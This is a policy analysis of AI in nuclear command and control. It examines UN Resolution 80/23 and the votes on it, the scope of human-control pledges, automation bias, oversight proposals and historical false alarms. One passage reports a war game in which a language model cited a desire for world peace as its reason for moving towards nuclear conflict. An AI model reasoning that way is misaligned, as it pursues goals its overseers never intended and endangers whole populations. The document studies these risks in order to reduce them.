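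Canada has no nuclear weapons, but it has a direct interest in the question because its officers serve in the joint aerospace warning command in Colorado, where American AI for missile warning could become part of their work. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed the A Coruña declaration of 2026, but it applies to military AI generally, so it is only indirect evidence of what these governments would accept in nuclear systems.

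The argument for working quietly inside the alliance is that members without nuclear weapons depend on the United States. Dolzikova argues that credible deterrence in Europe still needs American conventional and nuclear support, even as doubts about that support grow. According to *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian defence institute ICDS, European allies had the unspoken aim before the Ankara summit of avoiding a public argument with the United States. A text that divided the allies over nuclear command would have made such an argument harder to avoid, and might have encouraged Moscow to test their unity. Resolution 80/23, which all three nuclear allies opposed, forced the other members to take a position in public.

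Private consultation can be effective. A host government would have to send its own aircrew on a nuclear mission, so it has good reason to ask how planners chose the target and the route, and the United States has good reason to answer. But parliaments and the public cannot tell whether anyone has asked. A host could request a briefing on AI in nuclear planning and publicly confirm only that it had received one, without revealing secrets or causing a dispute.

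Software also creates a kind of dependence that the older arrangements did not. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), warns that whoever sets the standards for linking allied command systems will control how members operate and upgrade their forces. NATO responds that it keeps its Maven data on its own servers. That protects the data, but European staff could still find it hard to replace an American platform once they had built their procedures around it.

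France's offer of closer nuclear cooperation gives some allies another place to raise these concerns. The Netherlands has accepted an invitation to a strategic dialogue, and Norway announced in May 2026 that it and nine other European countries would discuss how French nuclear weapons can contribute to Europe's security. These talks may be a better setting than the Nuclear Planning Group for asking what France means by human control.

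## European states that want international rules, and the votes at the United Nations

Several European governments outside NATO think every country should have a say in how nuclear-armed states use AI. Austria, Ireland and Malta sponsored Resolution 80/23, which Mexico introduced and the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. Switzerland voted for it. The resolution demands human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) but does not forbid the use of AI in these systems. The United States, Britain and France still voted against it. Their 29 NATO allies all abstained in the committee vote and probably did so again in December.

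### Why states without nuclear weapons claim a say

The argument for international rules is that a nuclear war started by a software error would harm countries that had no part in the dispute and no means of preventing the error, so the safety of NC3 concerns all states, not only those that own the weapons. The preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) recalls a declaration from the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, in which governments agreed that all states should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, so that "the survival of humankind is not endangered".

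Zimbabwe also supported the resolution. Its delegate said that nuclear-weapon states should answer to "the entire international community", according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The three nuclear allies accept part of the premise. In a joint *Explanation of vote*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2025) acknowledged that a nuclear war would devastate "all mankind". But they refused to support several other resolutions, including an Austrian-led one on humanitarian consequences, because those texts implied that any use of nuclear weapons would be that devastating. A single weapon used at sea, for instance, might do little harm to distant countries. This objection is weaker against the AI resolution, which is about accidents. A false warning of a mass attack could lead to a large retaliatory strike,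 and nobody could count on the other side to respond with restraint.

Russia rejected the conclusion. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons because the subject is so sensitive. Those states certainly know far more about their own systems, and no rule would work without them. However, the resolution mostly requests information such as whether a state has a policy on AI, and other governments can ask for that without seeing inside its warning centres.

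Austria, Ireland and Malta also belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. Asking for better control of them is therefore slightly awkward, because a rule on how to command nuclear weapons safely might seem to imply acceptance that states will keep them. The sponsors therefore called for human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and wrote that measures to reduce risk are no substitute for disarmament. The Seoul Blueprint of 2024 had included a similar reservation for the same reason.

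A government can want international rules on nuclear AI without backing the ban treaty, as Switzerland does. It has not joined the treaty and abstained on the 2025 resolution supporting it. But it supported the AI resolution, which its delegate welcomed for raising "legitimate and important concerns" about international security.

### How Mexico won support for the text

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. It submitted the draft to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament before the Assembly takes its final votes. Austria and Malta were among the first five states to join Mexico as sponsors, and Ireland joined later.

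The consultations made the text milder. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had given up "a considerable portion" of its original ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support the text. Switzerland approved of the changes, which it said made the text more focused and balanced. Mexico assured the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and would create no new process or mechanism.

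These concessions probably helped with hesitant governments, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state. They also left a resolution that provides for little more than further discussion.

### What the resolution asks for

In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. The demand does not bind governments, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The paragraph also cannot be a ban on AI in these systems, since it covers systems that contain AI. The Assembly therefore asked for considerably less than the House of Lords committee had in 2023.

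The resolution's wording is close to that of the allies' 2022 pledge, but its scope is broader. The pledge covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision, while the resolution covers whole systems, which would include a communications network that had no critical part in a particular decision. But the resolution calls for "oversight", where the allies promised "involvement". An officer who watches an automatic system and can stop it (a human on the loop) is overseeing it, so the resolution may allow some arrangements of this kind that the pledge would exclude.

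The second paragraph, the most practical, urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into operation. The policies should also state that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Governments would then inform relevant forums of what they had done, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security, so they could withhold almost anything and still claim to have complied.

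Two phrases in that paragraph are unclear. "Nuclear-weapon states" normally means the five that the NPT recognises, which would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A machine could also "initiate" a decision in more than one way. The drafters presumably meant a system that orders a launch by itself. But in the American procedure a warning can start the emergency conference that eventually reaches the president, so software that raised the alarm without a human check would arguably also initiate a decision.

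Paragraph 3 calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, and leaves the work to existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties. It does not call for negotiations on a treaty. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution does not define AI or human control. It sets no limits on AI in early warning or decision support, requires no testing and names no body to check what states do. Switzerland complained that the text did not address what is specific to human control in the nuclear field or explain concretely how the follow-up should work. Both criticisms are fair, although a more specific text would probably have won fewer votes.

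### The disputed account of AI's faults

The Assembly expressed concern in the preamble that AI could reduce human control, distort the information available to leaders and shorten the time they have to act, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. In the sixth paragraph, it warned that technical weaknesses such as malfunction, intrusion and bias could produce hallucinations or misleading outputs, which in turn could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

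This was one of only two paragraphs on which the committee voted separately. It passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, noticeably less support than the resolution as a whole received. Switzerland abstained because, its delegate said, the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

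The first Swiss criticism is right, because any computer can malfunction and hackers can break into a rule-based program too. The paragraph is also muddled about automation bias, which it describes as affecting training data and the design of algorithms. Automation bias is a habit of the people who use a system, so better data would not cure it. The second criticism is less convincing, because the paragraph puts flawed "outputs and understandings" between the error and the catastrophe, which allows for a person who believes the output and acts on it.

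### How governments voted

The First Committee approved the text on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The country-by-country record in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that NATO's three nuclear-armed members voted against and its other 29 members abstained. The other five votes against came from Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina and Burundi.

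In December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The additional opponent was the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). That press release does not list the abstainers, but the 29 allies very probably voted as they had in October, since none of them opposed the resolution and the number of abstentions was the same.

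No state with nuclear weapons supported the text in committee. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. The resolution therefore sets out what a large majority of governments want from the nuclear-armed states and is not an agreement with them.

In the committee, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the only EU members outside NATO, voted in favour. France voted against, and the other 22 EU members abstained, including Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. Outside the EU, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino voted in favour, while Ukraine, Serbia, Georgia, Monaco and Bosnia and Herzegovina abstained. NATO membership predicted a European government's vote much better than EU membership did.

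### The three allies' objection

The three nuclear allies gave only one reason for opposing the resolution, which was that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. France delivered their joint statement after the committee vote. The statement also repeated their promise of human control in its full 2022 wording.

The complaint has a basis in the resolution's text. Its paragraph on opportunities concerns disarmament, where AI might help with verification and transparency, and does not mention that AI might catch a false alarm or protect a communications link from attack. Governments friendlier to the resolution noticed the same gap. Australia wanted more on the opportunities AI may offer, and Switzerland wanted more on how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. India argued that AI could improve NC3 and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan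 asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

But these governments voted differently. Australia and Switzerland supported the resolution, Japan and India abstained, and the three allies voted against. The missing benefits can explain a government's dissatisfaction, but not its vote against a text whose main demand it already claimed to meet. The preamble even quoted the Franco-British version of the pledge. For the United States, it cited only the narrower statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024, although Washington had signed the 2022 pledge too.

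The other separate vote was on paragraph 4, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda and contained no description of AI that could be called unbalanced. The committee kept the paragraph by 101 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and the three allies voted against it. This suggests that they objected to regular discussion of their command systems in the Assembly as well as to this particular text, though they did not say this in their statement.

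The United States had another motive. Its delegate asked for resolutions on nuclear weapons to come up every two or three years, to avoid repeating the same contentious votes. The delegate also argued that disarmament was not suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control. So the United States could have opposed another annual item even if it had nothing to hide about AI. Britain and France did not offer this explanation.

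No separate vote took place on paragraph 1, which demands human control, and apparently none of the three asked for one. Such a vote would have let them support the principle while opposing the rest. Instead, they voted against the whole text and restated the principle in their own words.

The Trump administration joined that restatement in October 2025, endorsing the full 2022 wording several months before shortening it in its own national report. The British Labour government also joined, which confirms that Britain still stands by a broader promise than the one about political control.

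Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, took a harsher view of the vote. Its *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* called the resolution an important step and said that the opposition and abstentions signalled "grave danger". Given what the three allies promised in the same statement, the votes are poor evidence that any government plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states more likely object to other governments telling them how to show that they have kept such a promise.

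### Why 29 allies abstained

The abstaining allies left little public explanation. None of the statements in the transcript of 3 November, when many delegations explained their votes, is a non-nuclear NATO member's account of its abstention. The chair gave Turkey the floor, but its words are missing from the transcript. Their other votes help to narrow down the reasons. The committee voted on these four resolutions on the same day, 31 October 2025:

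| Subject of the resolution | United States | Britain | France | The 29 other NATO members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Middle East free of nuclear weapons | Against | For | For | All for |
| Help for victims of nuclear use and testing | Abstained | Against | Against | All for |
| AI in nuclear command and control | Against | Against | Against | All abstained |
| Faster progress on disarmament commitments | Against | Against | Against | All against |

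Simple loyalty to the nuclear allies does not explain this pattern. The 29 supported a meeting on victims of nuclear weapons, although Britain and France voted against it and the United States abstained. The 29 also abstained on the AI resolution, whereas every NATO member opposed the resolution on disarmament commitments, which Ireland helped to sponsor. The three nuclear allies objected that Ireland's group had described alliances based on nuclear protection as "hastening nuclear decision-making". The AI resolution contained no such accusation, which may have made it easier for the other allies to abstain.

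In December the United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed, and against another on autonomous weapons. No other NATO member voted against either, and only Poland and Turkey abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution. European allies were thus willing to disagree openly with the United States about military AI as long as the subject was not nuclear command.

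The 29 most likely abstained because they agreed with the demand for human control but did not want to vote for outside scrutiny of forces that protect them. Abstaining also suited governments that prefer to raise nuclear matters privately inside the alliance. Some may have shared Japan's view that the text was unbalanced. But Japan voted to keep the subject on the agenda for another discussion, and among the 29 only Canada and Belgium, a likely host of American nuclear bombs, did the same. The other 27 abstained on that vote too.

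Australia relies on American nuclear protection but supported the resolution and both of the disputed paragraphs, which shows that an American ally could have voted in favour. Its delegate called the text an "important demand signal" for human control and for openness about nuclear policy, but stressed that nuclear-weapon states must be part of any future talks. Australia had more freedom than some European states because it has no seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and no aircrew with a nuclear mission. Its government was therefore less likely to face questions at home about what AI its own forces use in nuclear planning.

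### The follow-up in 2026

The resolution left the next steps to existing forums, and the parties to the NPT and to the ban treaty both had conferences due in 2026. Paragraph 2 of the resolution asks for published policies, and the American, French and Russian national reports for the NPT conference partly met that request. The reports affirmed human control but did not explain how each government ensures it.

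According to France, the five nuclear-weapon states also promised a dialogue on strategic risks. If they discuss AI there, they will do so in the kind of setting Russia asked for, without Austria, Ireland, Malta and Switzerland. The five could speak more frankly in private and might agree on something they would not accept from the General Assembly, but other countries would learn only what the five chose to publish.

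The ban treaty, which had 74 parties by October 2025, gives its supporters a separate forum. Because no nuclear-armed state has joined it, the parties can agree on stronger language about AI than the General Assembly could, but an appeal from them would not commit any government that has nuclear weapons.

Any of the sponsors can submit a new text under the Assembly's agenda item. They could meet the main complaint, without giving up much, by acknowledging that AI might help to detect false alarms or protect communications. Australia, Switzerland, Japan and India all asked for an acknowledgement of this kind. If the three nuclear allies opposed that text as well, it would suggest that their objection in 2025 had more to do with refusing to discuss nuclear command in the Assembly at all than with concern about balance.

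## What human control has to cover

Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. Some cover only the moment when a leader decides, one covers only what happens afterwards, and others also cover the warning and advice beforehand. A government bound only by a narrow promise could keep it and still let software shape almost everything its leader knows about an attack.

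Read literally, the main pledges reach these steps of a nuclear decision:

| Pledge | Operative words | Steps it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The three nuclear allies, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Warning, assessment, advice, sending the order and launch, wherever an action is critical |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same steps, though one person may be enough |
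| Britain, 2022 | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons | The prime minister's authorisation |
| American law, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Sending the order and launch |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The leader's choice |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications | Every step that runs on those systems |

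The allies' joint pledge goes further than any other by a nuclear-armed government, but its scope depends heavily on what "critical" means. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study, that three years after the pledge no state had fully explained which actions count as critical. They also point out that states use the term NC3 differently. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. The demand in Resolution 80/23 may therefore apply more broadly in the United States than in China.

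The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* protects a little more than its best-known phrase suggests. It also states that AI should not compromise the way weapons function or the checks that prove an order is genuine. But lawmakers welcomed AI in early-warning networks and in planning, so they evidently did not mean to keep it away from the information a president receives. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning as long as people give the final authorisation.

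### A worked case

Suppose a country's satellites detect several hot plumes and its radars then pick up objects heading towards its territory. Software merges the data and rates an attack as "highly likely". It lists three options: a strike on the enemy's missile silos, a larger strike that includes command centres, and waiting for the first impact. Duty officers pass the rating and the list upwards unchanged. The leader speaks to two advisers and picks the first option after four minutes, and crews launch the missiles.

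A government could launch its missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected off clouds for an attack and still keep its promises of human control. The launch would be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement because the leader made the choice. In Britain, it would also keep the promise of political control because the prime minister authorised the strike. In the United States, crews would have carried out the president's order, as section 1638 requires.

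It is doubtful whether this case met the joint pledge of 2022. The rating was clearly critical to informing the decision. Officers were involved, since they received and forwarded it, but the pledge also requires control, and it is hard to see how they controlled a judgement they neither made nor checked. The list of options raises a similar problem, because the leader could reject all three but was unlikely to think of a fourth in four minutes.

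This case casts doubt on another promise in the allies' 2022 paper, to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". A government could answer that the missiles' flight time set the limit and that the software saved a few minutes. That would be a fair answer if the leader had used those minutes to question the warning, but in this case nobody questioned it.

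Whether the United States keeps its 2026 promise depends on what "in the loop" means for information. On a loose reading, the officer who forwarded the rating was the human in the loop. A stricter reading would require someone who could have changed the rating and had some basis for doing so.

Resolution 80/23 is harder to apply. An officer who watched the software and could have stopped it was probably exercising oversight. But the software may also have initiated a decision, which the resolution calls for ruling out. It did so if its rating opened the emergency conference automatically, but not if a duty officer looked at the rating and chose to call the leader.

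Changing a few details removes most of the doubt. Suppose the officers can see the satellite and radar data separately, notice that the radar tracks are faint, and lower the rating to "possible" before passing it on. Suppose also that planners wrote the options months earlier and the software only retrieved them. The government would then have kept the 2022 pledge on any sensible reading, even with the same leader and the same four minutes. The two cases differ in what the officers could see and what they were allowed to change, and none of the pledges covers either.

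### Approving without controlling

Critics of the pledges think cases like this are more likely than a machine launching missiles by itself. Saltini and Pan argued in War on the Rocks in December 2024 that preventing an AI takeover of nuclear weapons "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". They were more worried about AI changing how people reach decisions. They wrote that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them.

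Ford, a former State Department official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the danger most people think of first is leaders handing their judgement to a machine, and that Biden and Xi addressed it. The host of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* on AI in NC3 described a less visible danger, which is that AI will influence nuclear decisions "whether decision-makers realize it or not". In the worked case, the leader might not know that software had produced the phrase "highly likely", and would then be unable to correct for its influence.

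Automation bias would make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. An officer can see that a screen has gone blank, but a confident, well-presented rating gives no sign that it is wrong. The study suggests that officers may be especially prone to automation bias because they are under pressure to decide faster and the average officer lacks the technical knowledge to judge the risk.

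To examine this, the study compares cadets at the US Military Academy with a similar sample of the general public, on the hypothesis that the cadets will show more automation bias. It also looks for algorithm aversion, the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Cadets are a sensible group to study because they will soon be officers, but they have not stood watch in a warning centre, and no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear alert. The study describes both habits as insufficiently tested in military decision support. The critics therefore have a plausible account of how people would lose control, but no measurement of how often nuclear staff would accept a false warning.

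An example with invented numbers shows why that rate matters. Suppose software produces 20 false warnings over several years, and an officer who checks a warning properly recognises nine out of ten false ones. If officers check all 20, they accept two as real. If they check half and approve the rest unchecked, they accept 11. In both cases a person approves or rejects every warning, so the government could claim to have kept a human in the loop. If the officers' only other evidence came from the same model, their checks would catch fewer false warnings.

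Telling officers to distrust the software would not solve this. Su and colleagues warn in a March 2025 paper that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that either mistake could matter if the output concerned an incoming attack. An officer who has seen several false ratings may dismiss a true one. A country that plans to launch before the warheads land could then lose missiles. That risk could also alarm leaders who fear a surprise attack and lead them to demand more automation.

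### Training, separate evidence and time

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning can reply that people have overruled warning systems before. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the false alarm of 1983, reported it as a malfunction. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the satellite warning. Petrov could not repair the system or inspect its workings, but he had a second source of evidence and was willing to contradict the computer.

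On this view, governments can preserve control by giving officers the same advantages. They could require the software to show what each sensor reported alongside the combined rating. Otherwise, an officer in Petrov's position might see only a single score and never learn that one set of sensors had detected nothing. Governments could also give junior staff explicit permission to lower a rating, and protect those who turn out to be wrong.

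Training could also help, particularly if ignorance of the technology contributes to automation bias. The American-led declaration of 2023 calls for training both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use. In nuclear command, the second group should include the leader's advisers, who would need to know what questions to ask about a rating. But Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, called exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because, he argued, no current model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis.

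Time is the hardest of these conditions to secure because it depends on how a country plans to use its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) recommends keeping meaningful human control and also judging the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture. The same program could leave a British prime minister with real control but an American president with very little, because missiles on submarines can be held for days, while those in silos may have to be launched within minutes, before they are destroyed. The United States could narrow this gap by relying less on launch under attack, but that would mean changing its nuclear strategy, which none of the pledges requires.

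The reply refutes the claim that people can never control a decision that AI informs. It does not show that the pledges as written ensure such control, because a government could keep most of them while skipping the training, merging the sensor data into one score and hurrying its officers.

### SIPRI's case against the loop

The March 2025 paper by Su and colleagues gives the fullest account of what the loop formula leaves out. They argue that the formula covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and so deals mainly with inadvertent use. It barely covers the intelligence, surveillance and conventional forces that could push a leader towards that decision. Even an agreement about AI in NC3 might not apply to early warning or delivery vehicles. States also have different procedures for authorising nuclear use and disclose different amounts about them, so one phrase can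 describe very different arrangements.

They think the formula became popular because a government can lower the risk of misperception by keeping a person in the decision, without changing its forces or strategy. They therefore expect any international rules in the short to medium term to take a similar approach.

The proposal has two tiers. All nuclear-armed states would first accept the general commitment to human control. They would then identify the nuclear systems in which advanced AI worries them most and set red lines for each. A red line might, for example, bar any learning system from rating the likelihood of an attack unless officers can see each sensor's data separately. The two-tier idea comes from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where some proposals would prohibit certain weapons and regulate the rest. States could update the second tier as the technology changed,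 and they would not need to agree on a general definition of AI first.

The main difficulty is secrecy. To set useful red lines, governments would have to disclose more about their command systems than they have so far, and Su and colleagues accept that the access needed to verify compliance is practically impossible. The second tier would probably have to begin as national rules that other governments took on trust. That would still be an improvement, because a government with a specific written rule would at least know when its own staff broke it.

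### Turning control into requirements

In their October 2025 study, Su and colleagues turn to the debate on autonomous weapons for more exact terms. A 2024 UN report, which summarises what states told the secretary-general, lists what human operators need: enough information about the system and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, to limit the system's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale, to change its objectives, and to interrupt it or switch it off.

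Definitions of autonomous weapons fit nuclear warning poorly. This list fits better because it describes the operator's powers, which an officer in a warning centre can also have. Officers would need enough of the underlying data to form their own view, and authority to change a rating. Commanders could allow software to track objects but forbid it to estimate an enemy's intentions. Advisers could ask for options that the software had not listed. Crews could switch the software off and continue with older equipment, which would have to be kept in working order.

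American policy may be an obstacle. For weapons in general, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Su and colleagues consider less demanding than its promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. Supporters of the general wording say that "in the loop" misleadingly implies constant human contact with a weapon until impact. That objection makes sense for a missile in flight, but it is much weaker for warning and advice, where people can question the software's output until the order is given.

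Officers with all these powers might still not use them, so a requirement would also have to include tests of what they do. Su and colleagues suggested in March that like-minded states agree on methods for testing AI relevant to nuclear decisions, including simulated attacks on the AI. A government could extend those tests to its staff by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how many reach the simulated leader. The results, which could stay secret, would give the government evidence that its officers exercise control. No pledge now requires such evidence.

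Several other proposals of 2025 and 2026 would have uneven effects on the worked case:

- Kimball wants automated "tripwires" that block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it. The leader and crews approved every step in the worked case, so this would change nothing there. His ban on AI selecting targets would have more effect if the software had composed the strike options itself.
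- Su and colleagues raise the idea of a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment that technology companies made in Seoul in 2024. It would help if officers realised that the software had gone wrong, but automation bias makes that less likely.
- The French defence ministry's ethics committee called in January 2025 for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution", whatever the AI does. This was advice on military AI in general. Applied to nuclear warning, it would make a named officer answerable for the words "highly likely", and that officer would have good reason to check them.
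- The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* (2025) proposes a common way to assess AI in NC3. Such a framework could separate the merging of sensor data from lower-risk work such as maintenance, although the proposal concedes that countries may have no means of verifying each other's human control.
- The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for military officials to report regularly on their AI tools and for independent audits. An auditor with the right clearance could find out how often officers overrule the software, and so detect the habit of waving warnings through.

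Of these, audits and named responsibility seem the most useful because they cover what happens between the sensor and the leader. Neither would require a government to publish how its systems work. In answer to a parliamentary question about AI in NC3, the British Ministry of Defence said in February 2025 that research was under way to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks in sensitive applications. The ministry could turn that research into requirements for audits and named responsibility without waiting for other countries.

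Some governments without nuclear weapons have a deeper objection, that emphasising human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the October study, their officials raised this in closed meetings, and it helps to explain why the United States dropped the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration. A detailed standard could increase this worry, since it might read like a description of how to order a nuclear strike properly. Adding the condition in Resolution 80/23, which demands control only until states eliminate the weapons, could address it.

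## Whether AI in warning and advice makes nuclear war more or less likely

AI could make nuclear war less likely by exposing false alarms and giving leaders more time, or more likely by producing new errors that people believe. No government has published a record of how machine learning performs in nuclear warning, so the evidence comes from past false alarms, calculations about rare events and experiments with language models. This evidence favours narrow tools that check sensors more than software that judges whether an attack is under way or recommends a response.

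### What better software could do

Depp and Scharre argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could have "world-ending effects" if governments used it badly in nuclear operations, but could reduce the risk of war if they used it well. They expected it to improve early warning and to make a country's forces more likely to survive an attack and strike back. Both improvements would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy who expects retaliation has less reason to attack. Leaders who trust that enough of their weapons will survive would also be under less pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

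AI could not detect a missile launch much earlier, because satellites already detect one almost at once and radar cannot detect the missiles until they rise into view. After detection, software could save time by comparing data faster and preparing a clearer briefing. It could provide much more warning, perhaps hours, by detecting launch preparations in satellite images. But such preparations may be an exercise or a precaution, and a leader who learned of them might be tempted to strike first.

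Software might also make fewer mistakes than people, because it processes every reading in the same way, while tired analysts overlook faint signals. A warning centre can miss fewer attacks by lowering its alarm threshold, but it will then have more false alarms. The main technical argument for using AI in warning is that a better model could reduce both kinds of error at once, because it would distinguish missiles from other objects more accurately.

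Chris McGuire and General Cotton both wanted more AI in NC3 for reasons like these. But Saltini notes that Cotton also called for research into "cascading effects" and unexpected behaviour in AI models, including cases where AI influenced nuclear decisions only indirectly. Some officials who want the technology therefore accept that they do not yet understand how it might fail.

### How it could fail

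In her 2025 brief for the European Leadership Network, Saltini writes that current deep-learning models are unreliable, opaque, vulnerable to cyberattack and hard to align with human values.

She explains that a model can hallucinate without malfunctioning. It works from statistical patterns in its training data and can give a confident answer even when those patterns do not fit the situation. An image model in a warning centre might therefore report a nonexistent missile or miss a real one.

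Officers cannot follow an opaque model's reasoning, so such errors are harder to catch. Researchers can make some models easier to interpret, but Saltini wrote that doing so reduced their performance. A government might have to choose between the most accurate warning model and one whose reasoning its officers could follow.

AI also gives attackers new ways to interfere, and Saltini considers existing defences inadequate. A hostile state could try to hide an attack from the software. A terrorist group, or a third country that wanted two others to fight, might instead try to make the software report an attack that isn't happening.

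Misalignment means that a model pursues a goal in a way its users did not intend. Saltini cites a war game in which a model gave a desire for world peace as its reason for a move towards nuclear conflict. She adds that the researchers had used standard models without adapting them. Further training could probably change the models' usual behaviour, but would not guarantee their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

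Saltini argues that an opaque image model with no backup would be a serious risk in early warning, but that the same model might be useful alongside an independent system if engineers had largely dealt with hallucinations and cyberattacks. Her rule is that a failure of AI must never lead to catastrophe, and she wants the European Union to fund research that would turn this rule into thresholds for particular uses. The rule is much harder to apply to advice than to sensors, because engineers can back up a sensor with another one, while the only backup for advice may be the leader's own judgement.

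Even software that works could make war more likely if it alarms a rival, as the SIPRI contributors warned in 2019. Saltini adds that other states might copy the technology or attack it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that governments' beliefs about technical progress also affect the risks they are willing to take with AI in nuclear systems.

Most specialists who write about the subject seem closer to Saltini's view than to McGuire's. In February 2025 Lin used the Perplexity chatbot to search for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022. Excluding arms control work and material from or about the US military, Lin found the prevailing view mostly negative. But a chatbot search is a rough way to survey a field, and specialists have had no operating record to base their views on.

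### What people caught in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace warning command, wrongly showed a large Soviet missile attack because a technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise into an operational computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

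The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead gives routine testing of an overworked computer system as the apparent cause. It also describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned the alarm was false. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or in June 1980.

People caused this alarm, and other people caught it by checking data that the training exercise could not affect. A simple software rule could have found the contradiction between the computer and the satellites in seconds. A learning system that judged the attack from NORAD's computer data alone might have done worse than the officers, because developers have to train such a system to recognise attacks using simulations like the one on the tape.

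American systems produced three more false alarms in May and June 1980, which investigators blamed on a failed computer chip and faulty message design, according to UPI (2019). On 6 June the computers generated almost the same false data as on 3 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that the 3 June alarm had led to an emergency conference call but that officers handled the 6 June alarm at a lower level. Some bomber crews still started their engines.

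The officers had learned from a single example in three days, which a machine-learning model could not normally do without retraining. But software that looked for unusual sensor readings, a use Agahi describes, might have found the fault before the first alarm. Learning so quickly was also dangerous, because the officers might have dismissed a real attack if it had produced similar data on 6 June.

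A modern image model might well have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, because satellites record such clouds every day and developers would have plenty of real examples. But if the training data lacked that particular angle of sun and satellite, the model might have confirmed the reported launches with high confidence.

A language model could have argued, as Stanislav Petrov did, that five missiles were too few for a real attack. It could also have argued that the missiles were meant to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger strike. Both arguments sound reasonable, and a better sensor would not have shown Petrov which to believe.

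These cases may make human judgement look better than it is, because any false alarm that people failed to catch could have started a war. But they show that separate evidence helped people more than faster analysis of the original warning would have.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

An invented example shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million. A warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. Even with a system this accurate, an alarm is probably false, because false alarms are about ten times as likely as attacks.

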